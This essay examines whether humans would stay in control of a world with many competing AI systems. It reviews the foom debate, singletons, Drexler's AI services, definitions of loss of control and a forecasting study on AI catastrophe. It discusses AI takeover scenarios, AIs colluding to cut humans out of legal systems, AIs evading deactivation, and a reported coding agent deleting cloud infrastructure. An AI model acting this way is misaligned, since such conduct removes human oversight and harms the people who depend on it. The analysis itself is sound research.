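# Would humans keep control of a world with many competing AI systems? The assumptions behind low estimates of catastrophe

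## The question and the argument for low risk

Careful forecasters disagree by a factor of more than a hundred about how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause a catastrophe for all of humanity. People who put the chance low often imagine a future with many AI systems, some far more capable than others, belonging to rival companies, governments and individuals. These systems trade, compete and monitor each other. Humans still own them, take advice from them and make the laws. If one system tried to take over, it would have to overcome all the others.

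An older and more famous view is that a single winner will emerge. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes how people who hold this view expect it to happen. Once AI systems do most AI research, the pace of progress depends on how good a developer's AI already is, so a developer with a slight lead improves faster and the lead grows. The leader uses this advantage to develop new weapons, and can eventually neutralise everyone else's defences with little loss to itself. Under what the paper calls the dominance doctrine, the people who built the winning system still control it at that point. The extinction doctrine largely accepts the same account of speed and power, but predicts that the builders will have lost control of the system.

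The dispute is over whether the world will contain many AI systems of comparable strength, and whether humans would keep control of such a world.

### The main terms

A multipolar world is a future in which several AI systems or their owners hold comparable power and none can overrule the rest. For example, five companies in three countries might each run systems of about equal strength, and any one that tried to dictate terms would face the other four. LessWrong's *Multipolar Scenarios*, a short wiki entry, defines the term more loosely, as any future in which no single AI or agent takes over. That would include a future in which a war had killed everyone. The narrower definition is more useful here because the argument for low risk requires powers that can stop each other.

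The opposite is a singleton, meaning a single decision-maker, human or AI, that nobody else can overrule. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term, and *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it by two powers. A singleton can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and it can control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A world dictatorship would be a singleton. A democratic world republic could also be one, as could a superintelligent machine (one far beyond human ability) if nobody could thwart it. If all advanced individuals came to accept the same values, or if one self-enforcing moral code spread to everyone, Bostrom would count the result as a single agency too. A world with a million AI systems could therefore still be a singleton in his sense.

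A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one agent or united group to take over the world against all opposition. The usual example is the Spanish conquest in sixteenth-century America, where a few hundred men twice brought down an empire of millions. In the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's work, some people objected that European diseases did much of the killing and that local rebels joined the invaders in large numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that an AI would find human allies too. Another commenter proposed the American monopoly on atomic bombs just after 1945, and someone replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany. So even with hindsight, people disagree about whether a given lead was decisive.

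Another wiki entry, the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, adds two qualifications. The advantage is relative to the opposition, so a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not do so today. And a group that could never rule the world might still be able to wreck it, since domination may be much harder than destruction.

A misaligned AI system is one whose goals differ from those its developers or users intended. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, repeats Nate Soares's example of a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer and kidnaps people to experiment on, because its stated goal didn't rule that out. A spam filter with slightly wrong goals is only a nuisance, but misalignment can become dangerous when the system has power.

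An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, including permanent loss of control over its future. Extinction from an engineered disease is a clear example. A less obvious example is a world where people live comfortably under an AI government they can never remove or redirect. A war that killed a billion people would not count if the survivors could rebuild.

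### From the 2008 debate to AI services

The debate between the two pictures took its modern form in late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky spent weeks arguing on a blog about whether one AI could improve itself so fast that it left the rest of the world behind. They called this process "foom". Their posts are the core of Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

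Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to improve a set of tools in private, using each generation to build the next, until its costs are so low that it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade anyone to invest. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who had this kind of plan for computers and whose team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart lost most of his funding a few years later and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools take thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He added that leaders pull away less when information leaks, when rivals share standards, and when firms buy their inputs from one another.

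Yudkowsky thought the comparison with Engelbart's team missed what was special about AI. He focused on how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement, and he considered the team a weak case because human brains still did the thinking. Hanson took him to be predicting that one AI could go from unimportant to world-beating in about a week, a rise he put at some sixty doublings of capability. Yudkowsky replied that his argument would work just as well if the rise took two years. In *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, Hanson still finds it "quite unlikely" that one team could find an innovation powerful enough to take it from tiny to world takeover within a few weeks.

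Readers remember the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky for the question of speed, but the two also disagreed about what happens if no single AI gets ahead, which bears more directly on a world with many AIs. As Yudkowsky described it, Hanson was content with a future in which AIs with arbitrary motives do nearly all the productive work in the solar system. He thought humans would be safe under a legal system descended from today's, because AIs would fear that breaking it would endanger their own legal protections. Hanson himself said that future people would probably keep enforcing limited property rights, such as rights to land, just to keep the peace among themselves. Even unproductive survivors from our time would then receive a tiny share of an enormous income, and could live on it.

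Yudkowsky disagreed. He had written that if humans were genuinely selfish, the economy would fall apart or have to spend vastly more on policing itself. Hanson objected that economists understand quite well how thoroughly selfish creatures cooperate, and that the extra policing would be modest. Yudkowsky replied that his claim was about selfish humans, whose attention is limited. He expected AIs to have no trouble coordinating to "cut the legacy humans out of their legal systems", because an AI can inspect its advisers' source code and watch all its investments at once.

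Bostrom was at first more sympathetic to a single winner. In 2005 he judged it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, and he thought a good one could end arms races and stop evolutionary pressure from pushing society somewhere dreadful. He also recognised that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compared humanity's position in the face of a machine superintelligence with that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas. His chapter on multipolar outcomes is also troubling. It starts from what became of horses once engines could do their work. Bostrom worries that when machines can do everything a worker can, and can be copied cheaply, wages will fall below what a human needs to live, even if nobody attacks anyone.

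Drexler shifted the discussion by asking why anyone would build an all-purpose agent. Companies want tasks done, and they can use what he calls comprehensive AI services, a large and growing collection of systems that each do a bounded job, including developing new services. His standard example is a translation system that might draw on superhuman knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology but still only translate. Research would speed up enormously as AI took over more of it, but the improvement would happen across many tools and laboratories, with no one machine rewriting itself.

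Drexler concludes that by the time somebody builds a dangerous general agent, the rest of the world will already have, or could readily have, services of comparable ability on its side. He separates "supercapabilities", which are enormous by today's standards, from "superpowers", which an agent has only if nobody else has anything similar. In a prepared world, a hostile agent would have supercapabilities but not superpowers. Drexler wants defenders to prepare by running contests between simulated attackers and defenders, deploying well-resourced security systems before they need them, and then keeping up surveillance and enforcement indefinitely. He also grants that accelerating research might concentrate capability in one leading organisation, so that the many services would have a single owner.

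Later writers have asked whether humans should want a multipolar world at all. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively argue that they should. Suppose each new superintelligence has a one in ten chance of sharing humanity's values. If a single system defeats all the others, there is a one in ten chance that the winner shares those values. If a large population of systems survives, about a tenth will share them, and humans may also gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. This calculation assumes that the systems' values vary independently. If every developer trains its systems in much the same way, they could easily all turn out aligned or all misaligned, and having many of them would then help very little. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also warn that humans could become civilian casualties in long wars among superintelligences.

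The AI industry of late 2026 resembles the many-AI picture in several ways. Rival companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, offer models of closely matched ability, and Chinese developers follow some months behind with models anyone can download. Companies run these models as agents, often in large teams, though the models are far more general than the services Drexler had in mind.

### Six premises

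A low estimate here means a probability of about one per cent or less that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. To argue for a low estimate from the expectation that many AI systems will compete, one has to rule out several different ways for things to go wrong. Six premises would together be enough to do this.

1. Power stays spread among many AI systems. No system, company or state gains a decisive strategic advantage over the others.
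2. Humans using AI tools can hold their own. A government with AI advisers and AI-run defences remains a match for an AI system that acts on its own account, even one that thinks much faster than any official.
3. AI systems check one another and do not combine against humans. When one of them cheats or attacks, others detect it, and they have reason to report or resist it instead of joining in.
4. Powerful AI systems do better by trade and law than by seizure. A system that could take human property by force would still gain more from keeping contracts and courts in working order.
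5. Competition does not itself push humans out of decisions. Firms and armies under pressure from rivals keep people in charge of the choices that matter.
6. No single actor or chain of accidents can destroy everyone. This has to cover a terrorist group with AI help in designing a virus, and also a crisis between automated armies that nobody meant to start.

The first four premises concern AI systems that might try to take power, or humans who might use them to take it. Premise 5 concerns an unintended loss of control, and premise 6 concerns destruction, which does not require control of anything.

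This list is reconstructed from claims that different people have made in different places, and few of them would accept all six. Hanson is the best-known defender of premises 1 and 4, and his remark about AIs fearing for their legal protections supports part of premise 3. Yudkowsky rejects premises 1 and 3 outright. Drexler is the main source for premise 2 and is neutral on premise 1. He is also known for supporting premises 3 and 5. For premise 3, he argues that collusion among AI systems is easy to disrupt. For premise 5, he argues that a machine able to make excellent decisions could equally well offer excellent options to a human, who would then have little reason to give up the choice. Premise 6 has the least support in this early literature. Drexler's well-defended world would satisfy it, but he lists bad actors with powerful services among the risks of his proposal.

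Some people reach a low estimate without these premises. Amadori and colleagues describe a "replacement doctrine", which holds that AI will take over many human tasks without making a military takeover or human extinction possible. Someone who believes this hardly needs premises about how superhuman systems would treat each other. People can also accept one of the premises without expecting things to go well for humans. Hanson, for example, expects humans of the present era, if they last, to live on the margins of a far richer world that others run.

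## What it would mean for humans to control a world of many AI systems

People on both sides of this debate use "in control" to mean at least four different things. In a world with many AI systems, humans could have some of these kinds of control without the others, so it matters which kind people expect humans to keep when they argue that the risk is low.

### Four kinds of control

The narrowest kind of control is correction, the ability to change what a particular AI system does or to switch it off. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses a similar idea when it describes loss of control as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", according to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). Steering is broader: it is the ability to influence what all the systems bring about together, such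 as the level of unemployment or the risk of war. A veto is the ability to stop a large change that people don't want, such as a plan to hand the courts over to AI. Good treatment means only that people are safe and prosperous, whoever makes the decisions.

There are already cases where humans could correct each system but did not steer the overall outcome. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes two Amazon booksellers whose pricing programs reacted to each other until a book cost more than 23 million dollars. Either seller could have switched off their own program, but nobody had chosen the price. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) gives the example of a prediction market in which AI agents bet on future events and the price serves as a forecast. If the agents copy the first few bets and drown out minority views, the forecast will be poor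 even though each agent is competent. The paper suggests delaying publication of the overall positions or rewarding agents for bringing different information. Both remedies change the market's rules rather than the individual agents, so steering seems to need different tools from correction.

People can also steer without having a veto. Suppose a parliament sets yearly targets for housing, jobs and pollution, and the AI systems that run the economy meet them. The charter that establishes this arrangement lets the systems amend it without asking parliament. Parliament steers well as long as the charter stands, but it can't block an amendment that abolishes the targets.

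A veto doesn't guarantee good treatment either. Tenants may be able to block the demolition of their building but still be unable to make the landlord repair the heating. Similarly, humans might keep the power to reject any new constitution while AI-run firms had less and less reason to serve them. Good treatment can also exist without a veto or any other kind of control, as it does for a gorilla in a well-run reserve.

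### What a controller needs

Chin and colleagues complain that people write at length about losing control without first defining control. They define it as the ability to set goals that one could plausibly attain, and then to attain them reliably. A lottery winner didn't control the draw, because they couldn't have won it reliably. The goals also must not be certain to come about anyway, so nobody controls the sunrise.

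On this account, a controller must be able to set goals and replace them when circumstances change. It also needs a working control loop, in which it senses what is going on, decides what to do, intervenes, and senses again. It must have enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in its way, and the people and machines it relies on must have goals that fit well enough with its own. For example, a delivery company can control its deliveries without driving the trucks, by choosing routes, tracking parcels and paying bonuses. If a driver steals a truck, the company loses control of the parcels inside, even though the driver still controls them.

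The technical word for capacity is "variety", which Chin and colleagues take from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby. It means the range of situations a controller can respond to, and Ashby's law is that this range must match the range of disturbances the environment produces. A heater that copes with ordinary winters lacks the variety for a blizzard, and so does a powerful heater whose thermostat takes a reading once a year. The number of disturbances also matters, since a defence system that can shoot down any one missile may fail against a thousand. Similarly, an official who could competently review any single decision by an AI system may have no control over a system that makes a million decisions a day.

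Chin and colleagues distinguish intrinsic variety, what a system can do, from effective variety, what it will actually do. This helps explain the difference between formal control, a right to change what happens, and effective control, the ability to change it. For example, a regulator might have the legal right, the staff and the switch to shut down an AI system, but never do so because several hospitals would stop working. Shutting the system down would then be part of the regulator's intrinsic variety but not its effective variety.

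Formal control can also fail when people skip routine checks. In May 2026 Starbucks Korea promoted a tumbler called a "tank" on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that an AI tool had reportedly suggested. Seven people took part in a four-stage approval process. According to the reports that Chin and colleagues cite, some of them signed without opening the attachments, and someone added the slogan later without getting it approved.

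AI can take part in any stage of the control loop. Police forces use it for sensing when they search for faces in a crowd, and some have arrested the wrong person as a result. An American general has described using ChatGPT to help with command decisions. At the intervention stage, an Amazon coding agent reportedly deleted and rebuilt part of the company's cloud service in December 2025, which led to a 13-hour outage. A self-driving car performs the whole loop. Earlier weapons widened the range of things an army could do. Chin and colleagues think military AI is different because it also helps decide what the army will do.

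AI can also weaken human control without taking part in decisions. Fake evidence is now easy to make and hard to check, so courts may get more of it than they can handle. People may also lose some of their own abilities. In trials by Liu and colleagues, described by Chin and colleagues, people who had worked on fractions with an AI assistant solved 57 per cent of the test problems after losing it, compared with 73 per cent for people who had never had one.

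These cases show why one party can lose control without another gaining it. When fake evidence overwhelms a court, the court loses control and no AI system gains it. Many parties can also lose at once. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together had 88 per cent of the market for supplying language models to businesses in 2025, so a fault in one company's models could disable thousands of customers who have nothing else in common. Parties can also gain together, as the company and its drivers do when the parcels arrive on time. Sometimes one party does gain control at another's expense, for example when a government uses AI to restrict what its citizens can say. But in a multipolar world we need to ask more than how power is divided between humans and AI systems, or among the AI systems, because power could be evenly balanced with nobody in control of the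 result.

The definition is so broad that someone who misses a train has lost control. Chin and colleagues accept this, and say that what matters is whose control fails, at what level, and whether they can recover. A harder problem is that people could count as being in control because they had stopped wanting anything the AI systems would refuse. Chin and colleagues can partly answer this, since they treat a drift of everyday goals away from a person's deeper ideals as a failure of control. But that answer doesn't work if the ideals drift too, because there is then no fixed standard to compare the goals with.

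### What the official definition covers

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses a much narrower definition. Under it, humans have lost control when at least one general-purpose AI system has come to "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control would be impossible or enormously expensive.

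Every AI system could obey its owner, with each company's systems doing what the company asks and each army's systems following orders, and the combined result could still be something that no owner wants and none can stop. On the natural reading, the definition does not cover this case, because each system is under somebody's control. A broader reading would cover it, because nobody controls the whole population of systems, but the rest of the chapter makes that reading difficult. It lists three conditions for loss of control: AI systems able to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives them the opportunity. Obedient systems would normally lack the tendency, although the report allows for a person who deliberately instructs an AI to undermine control.

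A footnote restricts the chapter to "active" loss of control and sets aside the "passive" kind, in which society relies so heavily on AI for decisions and other important functions that human control weakens. The report discusses some similar scenarios in a separate chapter on human autonomy. This division makes sense because a rogue system and an over-reliant society call for different remedies. But a reader can accept everything the report says about loss of control, judge the active kind very unlikely, and still have no view on whether humans would be in control.

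*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compares several other definitions and finds no common one. An emergency-planning report from the research organisation RAND refers to human oversight failing to constrain an autonomous AI. A statement from an international meeting of experts in Shanghai includes catastrophic and existential risk in its definition, so a harmless event could not count as a loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) required only that there be "no clear path to regaining control", while the 2026 edition refers to regaining control as extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its incident-response plans on the difference between those two conditions. It also notes that even an irreversible loss of control need not end in extinction, and that outcomes could range from a dystopia to the complete marginalisation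 of humanity.

Giving the public, and not just the owner, a say in each AI system might help close the gap. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) proposes something like this under the name "collective control". It suggests using group decision methods, such as those studied in social choice theory, to settle the many choices in building and deploying an AI system that affect different groups. This would change whose wishes a system serves. However, the paper intends the framework for the small and middle scale, and a thousand systems that each answered to a different public could still produce a result that none of those publics had chosen.

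### How the sorting of outcomes changes an estimate

In *Stages of Survival*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz sorts possible futures by who is in control and whether the result is catastrophic. Either the world permanently lacks artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever a human mind can), or humans keep control of it, or AGIs take control. The last two can each go well or badly, which makes five outcomes. He says that people disagree about how to classify many scenarios, and that this is an underappreciated reason their estimates of doom differ.

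To see how large the effect could be, suppose two forecasters agree on every probability in the following table. The numbers are invented.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| The world never has AGI | 10% |
| Humans keep control and avoid catastrophe | 69% |
| Humans keep control and cause a catastrophe | 0.5% |
| AGIs take control and treat people well | 20% |
| AGIs take control and the result is plainly terrible | 0.5% |

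Two forecasters expect exactly the same events but disagree about what counts as a catastrophe. One thinks good treatment is what matters and reports a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, which counts as a low estimate. The other thinks being ruled forever is a catastrophe, however kind the rulers are, and reports 21 per cent.

Existential catastrophe is defined to include permanent loss of control over humanity's future, so the second forecaster is closer to being right. But the loss has to be permanent to count. If humans could take power back in three quarters of the worlds where AGIs rule kindly, only 5 of the 20 percentage points would count, and the estimate would be 6 per cent. So anyone who gives an estimate should say whether it includes benevolent AI rule, and whether they expect humans to be able to end that rule.

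Agreement on these classifications may be hard to get. In *The Crux List*, Mowshowitz mentions an online thread that described 20 concrete futures and asked which were catastrophic, and people disagreed strongly about most of them. He suggests it would be more correct to ask how valuable each future is relative to the others than to force a yes or no. That seems right in principle, though it would require twenty disputed judgements instead of one. Even extinction needs some interpretation. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves notes that humanity will certainly die out eventually, if only because the universe will become unable to support life, so the catastrophe has to be premature extinction.

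*Stages of Survival* also divides the future into stages, several of which concern worlds with many AGIs. In one stage, many people have access to capable AGIs and humans control all of them. In another, some AGIs have escaped control but the balance of power favours the rest. In a later stage, most AGIs are outside human control but humans still control the future, which would be steering without correction. Mowshowitz finds it hard to see how such a world could last, and calls it "implausible if not contradictory". The best mechanism he can suggest is that competition keeps the AGIs' profits at zero while humans keep the power to tax and enforce laws, so the AGIs never accumulate wealth.

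He expects a world with many AGIs to move from human control towards AGI control unless something stops it, partly because some people will deliberately set their own AGIs free. The optimists describe a world like the earlier stages of this shift, and they would need to explain what keeps it there. A reader of the post objected that AGI might be useful without being very powerful, in which case the world would not fit neatly into any of his categories. His categories do assume that AGI is powerful enough for control of it to decide the future.

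### A market, a monarch and a minority shareholder

In the Flash Crash of 2010, ordinary trading algorithms fell into a rapid feedback loop and briefly crashed the stock market. Each firm could correct its own algorithm, but nobody controlled prices. Nobody controls them on a normal day either, and markets are useful largely because prices respond to many separate decisions. It would be odd to call this a general loss of human control, since exchanges can suspend trading and governments can rewrite the rules. People keep this veto over the market only while they can act quickly enough and can do without the market for a while. If a city depended on automated trading for each day's food, its government might be unable to close the market even if it still had the right to.

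Every act of the British parliament needs royal assent, and no monarch has refused it since 1708. The monarch is treated very well and has a formal veto, but has very little effective control over the law. Humans who approved whatever their AI advisers put in front of them would be in a similar position. They would be worse off in one respect, because the powers that monarchs lost went to other people, who can remove a government they dislike, whereas no human would hold the powers that humanity as a whole had given up.

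A minority shareholder can have a veto without being able to steer the company. In a British company, a simple majority of votes is enough to appoint directors, but changing the company's constitution takes three quarters. Someone with 30 per cent of the votes can therefore block a new constitution but may be unable to choose any of the directors. Someone with 2 per cent can do neither, although they receive the same dividend on each share as everybody else. Hanson expects that humans could live on a tiny share of an enormous income, which would put them in the position of this smaller shareholder. Small shareholders often do well, but they are protected by courts that the majority doesn't run, and they can sell their shares. Humans in an AI-run economy would have nowhere else to go, and the courts would protect them only if the AI systems had reasons to respect the law.

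### Whether humans control the present world

One objection is that humans don't control the world now. Nobody chose the present climate or distribution of wealth, and large organisations follow procedures that most of their staff would like to change. Chin and colleagues cite Lee (2021) for the argument that people never had control and so cannot lose it. They also discuss Watson and Brezovec (2025), who argue that an outsider can disturb a complex social system but never command it, and who recommend learning how the system works and shaping its conditions.

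Chin and colleagues reply that shaping conditions is a way of controlling something. A shepherd with a dog gets the flock into the field without commanding each sheep. Their example at the scale of humanity is the ozone layer. Scientists detected that it was thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, the bans worked, and the layer is gradually recovering. Humanity plainly doesn't usually steer this well, but even one success shows that "never had control" is too strong.

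The objection succeeds against anyone who demands full steering. But by that standard the catastrophe happened long ago, which suggests that the standard is wrong. People now have a more modest kind of control. Governments and companies need soldiers, officials and workers to carry out their decisions, and a decision fails if enough of them refuse. This gives people a crude veto even when nobody is steering, and it doesn't depend on any written right. AI systems that did all of these jobs could remove that veto while obeying their owners perfectly. People also tend to make different mistakes, so someone somewhere can usually notice an error and correct it. Chin and colleagues worry that a few similar models, trained on overlapping data, would make the same mistakes everywhere.

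So the argument for low risk requires that humans keep an effective veto, including the power to undo changes, but not that they steer a world of many AI systems better than they steer this one. A right to refuse proposals is little help against gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence through many small replacements without ever voting on the whole change.

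## What low and high estimates of catastrophe assume

In April 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk and paid them to argue about it for eight weeks. The two sides finished nearly as far apart as they had started. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that at the end the median sceptic put the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12 per cent, and the median member of the "concerned" group put it at 20 per cent. The participants also wrote down their reasons, so the study is a good record of what people who give low estimates believe.

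### Who took part

Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events, usually no more than two years ahead. The other two were experts in relevant fields. The members of the concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended many of them.

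The organisers chose sceptics who had already put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 per cent and concerned participants whom they expected to put it above 10 per cent, so a large gap was certain from the start. The sceptics came from a bigger tournament in 2022, which did not select people for disagreeing. In that tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38 per cent. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion in the tournament moved neither side much.

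Estimates also varied widely around each group's median. The sceptics' final estimates ranged from 0.0001 per cent to 2 per cent, and the concerned group's from 2.4 per cent to 55 per cent, so the highest estimate among the sceptics was close to the lowest in the concerned group.

The disagreement probably didn't come from misunderstanding, since by the end both groups could list the other's best arguments fairly accurately. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, much of it on an online forum. Every two weeks each person also had a call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarise the other's view. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25 to 20 per cent, but three of the six people who lowered their estimates credited the way governments and the public had reacted to AI that spring, just after the release of GPT-4.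 *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), published in the journal *Risk Analysis*, later presented the study as an exploration of the limits of "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out what would settle their dispute.

### What the question left out

The study defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than one trillion dollars a year. A prosperous world under AI rulers whom nobody could remove would not count. One concerned participant lowered their estimate from 65 to 55 per cent partly because they now gave more weight to an AI takeover that leaves people alive. This shift would not have been a reason to lower the estimate if the definition had included permanent loss of control.

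The participants answered several broader questions as well, and the gap between the groups depends heavily on which question one looks at.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction or lasting collapse by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI causes the deaths of over 60% of people within five years, by 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Any of six bad outcomes before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Any of the six between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
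| Any of the six between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Any of the six within a thousand years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force in events | 2450 | 2045 |

The six bad outcomes were three kinds of extinction (through deliberate human misuse, by the AI's intention, or by accident), the human population falling by more than half, and two kinds of widespread misery. Misery meant that people in the median country rated their lives below 4 out of 10, compared with about 5.7 in 2020 to 2022. The medians for the separate periods don't add up to the thousand-year figure because the median answer to each question can come from a different person.

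For extinction or collapse by 2100, the concerned group's median estimate is about 170 times the sceptics'. For the six bad outcomes over the same period, it is less than five times as high, and over a thousand years the two groups nearly agree. So most of the sceptics thought that very bad outcomes would probably come later or leave survivors, not that AI was safe. One of them said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

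The last row of the table matters most for the question of control. It shows when participants expected AI to be at least as dominant over humans as humans were over other species in 2023. Three of the eleven sceptics answered "never", but the median sceptic expected it to happen eventually, and one wrote that a vastly superintelligent AI would of course take power. Some participants did not regard AI dominance as a bad outcome. Whether it would be an existential catastrophe in the sense used here depends on whether humans could reverse it. The sceptics' 0.12 per cent is therefore not quite a low estimate of existential catastrophe in that sense, because the question they answered leaves out most of the ways humans could survive but permanently lose control.

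### Four sources of disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues traced the dispute to four main differences.

The first assumption is about timing. Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform humans in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields of cognitive work by 2100 (the median probabilities were 90 per cent for the sceptics and 88 per cent for the concerned). But the sceptics expected a long delay between that point and AI that surpasses humans in everything that matters. They mentioned slow progress in robotics, a long tail of tasks that still need people, and the time companies take to adopt anything new. The median sceptic also gave a 20 per cent chance that people would develop such AI but not deploy it widely.

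The concerned participants also thought that a very capable AI would probably acquire goals that made human extinction useful or an acceptable side effect. The sceptics replied that few of the many possible goals require killing everybody, and that systems trained on human data are likely to pick up human values.

Low estimates also assume that killing everyone would be difficult. One sceptic pointed out that about three quarters of Papua New Guinea's people live in rural areas at subsistence level, so if only they survived, there would still be more than 7 million humans. Concerned participants answered that a superintelligent AI could change the world first, for example by gradually reducing the number of people in remote places.

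Finally, the sceptics expected society to respond well to danger. They thought there would be warning signs of harmful AI, and that governments would then act. The concerned group doubted this, citing climate change and several near misses with nuclear weapons.

Only the last two of these differences bear directly on the six premises. A good social response would support premise 2, that humans with AI tools can hold their own, and perhaps also premise 5, if regulators insist on keeping people in charge. The difficulty of killing everyone supports premise 6. Someone who relies on timing needs none of the premises before 2100, because they expect the world those premises describe to arrive later. If hardly any AI systems have dangerous goals, it matters much less whether AI systems would check one another.

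### What the sceptics wrote about many AI systems

The argument that AI systems will offset one another did appear in the discussions, but it was a minor theme. Some of the sceptics brought it up in passing (the names here are aliases from the study):

- Kim thought that AI systems which wanted to survive would try to stop anyone from developing deadlier ones, and that humans would have AI systems to defend them.
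- James expected people to build AIs that search for misaligned AIs, and further AIs to watch the searchers. He compared this to an immune system in which humans are the killer T-cells.
- Ike listed several points at which an attack on humanity could fail, one of them being countermeasures by humans with access to AIs of nearly equal ability.
- Another sceptic had worried about a military AI arms race, but came to suspect that it might not add much risk. A national military system that is poorly connected to the rest of the world could act as a firewall if some other AI tried to seize power.

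Stella, a member of the concerned group who was summarising the other side's case, gave the fullest version, which combines premises 1, 3 and 4. Most stories in which an AI wipes out humanity assume that it is much smarter than every other agent, not only humans. Even a superintelligent AI might be unable to break into military computers if many other systems were almost as clever and had a stake in preventing it. A large community of AIs with different interests might also have reason to preserve existing social and economic arrangements. This argument depends on AI progress being smooth, so that nobody gets far ahead.

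Kim's argument has a weakness that the others partly share. An AI that suppresses rivals to protect itself has the same reason to stop humans from building new rivals. It would keep other AI systems in check, but it would also take an important decision away from people.

A sceptic called Blake gave some support to premise 4, that powerful systems do better by trade than by seizure. Blake argued that violence brings risks and losses, and that an AI can make use of humanity without defeating it. Another sceptic, Flint, asked why an AI should not settle for subjugation or uneven cooperation. The study counted this as a reason to lower the estimate. But permanent subjugation would be an existential catastrophe as defined here, so it would be a reason to raise the estimate.

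The sceptics wrote least in support of premise 5, and two of them raised their estimates for reasons that count against it. One came to think that AI tools might become so useful that people could not live without them and would use them where the tools could do harm. The other worried about a period in which AI systems exert more and more control over humans without yet being clearly superior.

The best-documented low estimate comes from superforecasters, who reached it mainly for reasons other than an expectation of many competing AI systems. It therefore gives little support to arguments based on that expectation.

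### What has changed since 2023

Rosenberg and colleagues hoped to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring the groups closer together. The best one, on dangerous capabilities, was whether METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, or a similar group would conclude that leading models can effectively plan their own replication, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation "in the wild". The median sceptic gave this a 1 per cent chance and the median concerned participant 25 per cent.

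Even learning the answer to this question would be expected to shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Most of the convergence would come from a "no", which would reassure the concerned side. A "yes" would raise the median sceptic's estimate to 1 per cent according to the study's main text, or to 0.25 per cent according to an appendix. But a "yes" would also reassure some concerned participants. One of them, Ume, would lower an estimate of 60 per cent to 3 per cent, reasoning that an AI that openly demonstrated such abilities would most likely be aligned.

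The question stays open until the end of 2030, and whether current models already meet its conditions depends on how strictly one reads the third. On an easy reading, an AI avoids deactivation if its other copies start a new one whenever one is switched off. On a hard reading, it has to break into well-guarded data centres and keep running there, which would take a team of human engineers. Today's agents could plausibly meet the easy version, and 1 per cent now looks too low for that. But meeting the hard version would be much better evidence of danger. James made a similar point in 2023 when he said a model might only barely have all three abilities, and might never use them to hurt anyone.

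Forecasts of AI progress have had a clearer test. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in 2025. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of more recent forecasts and found that almost everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public missed by the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd was more bullish than most, but he had predicted that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. They had reached 94 per cent by September.

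The superforecasters' errors in the predictions Todd scored don't show that they are equally wrong about catastrophe. Those predictions were about things like benchmarks and revenue, and someone can be wrong about those but right about whether an AI would want to kill people or could do it. The sceptics had also said that many advances in capability would not change their estimates. For example, the median sceptic's estimate was 0.12 per cent whether or not they assumed that by 2030 an AI could reliably write 10,000 lines of code without a bug.

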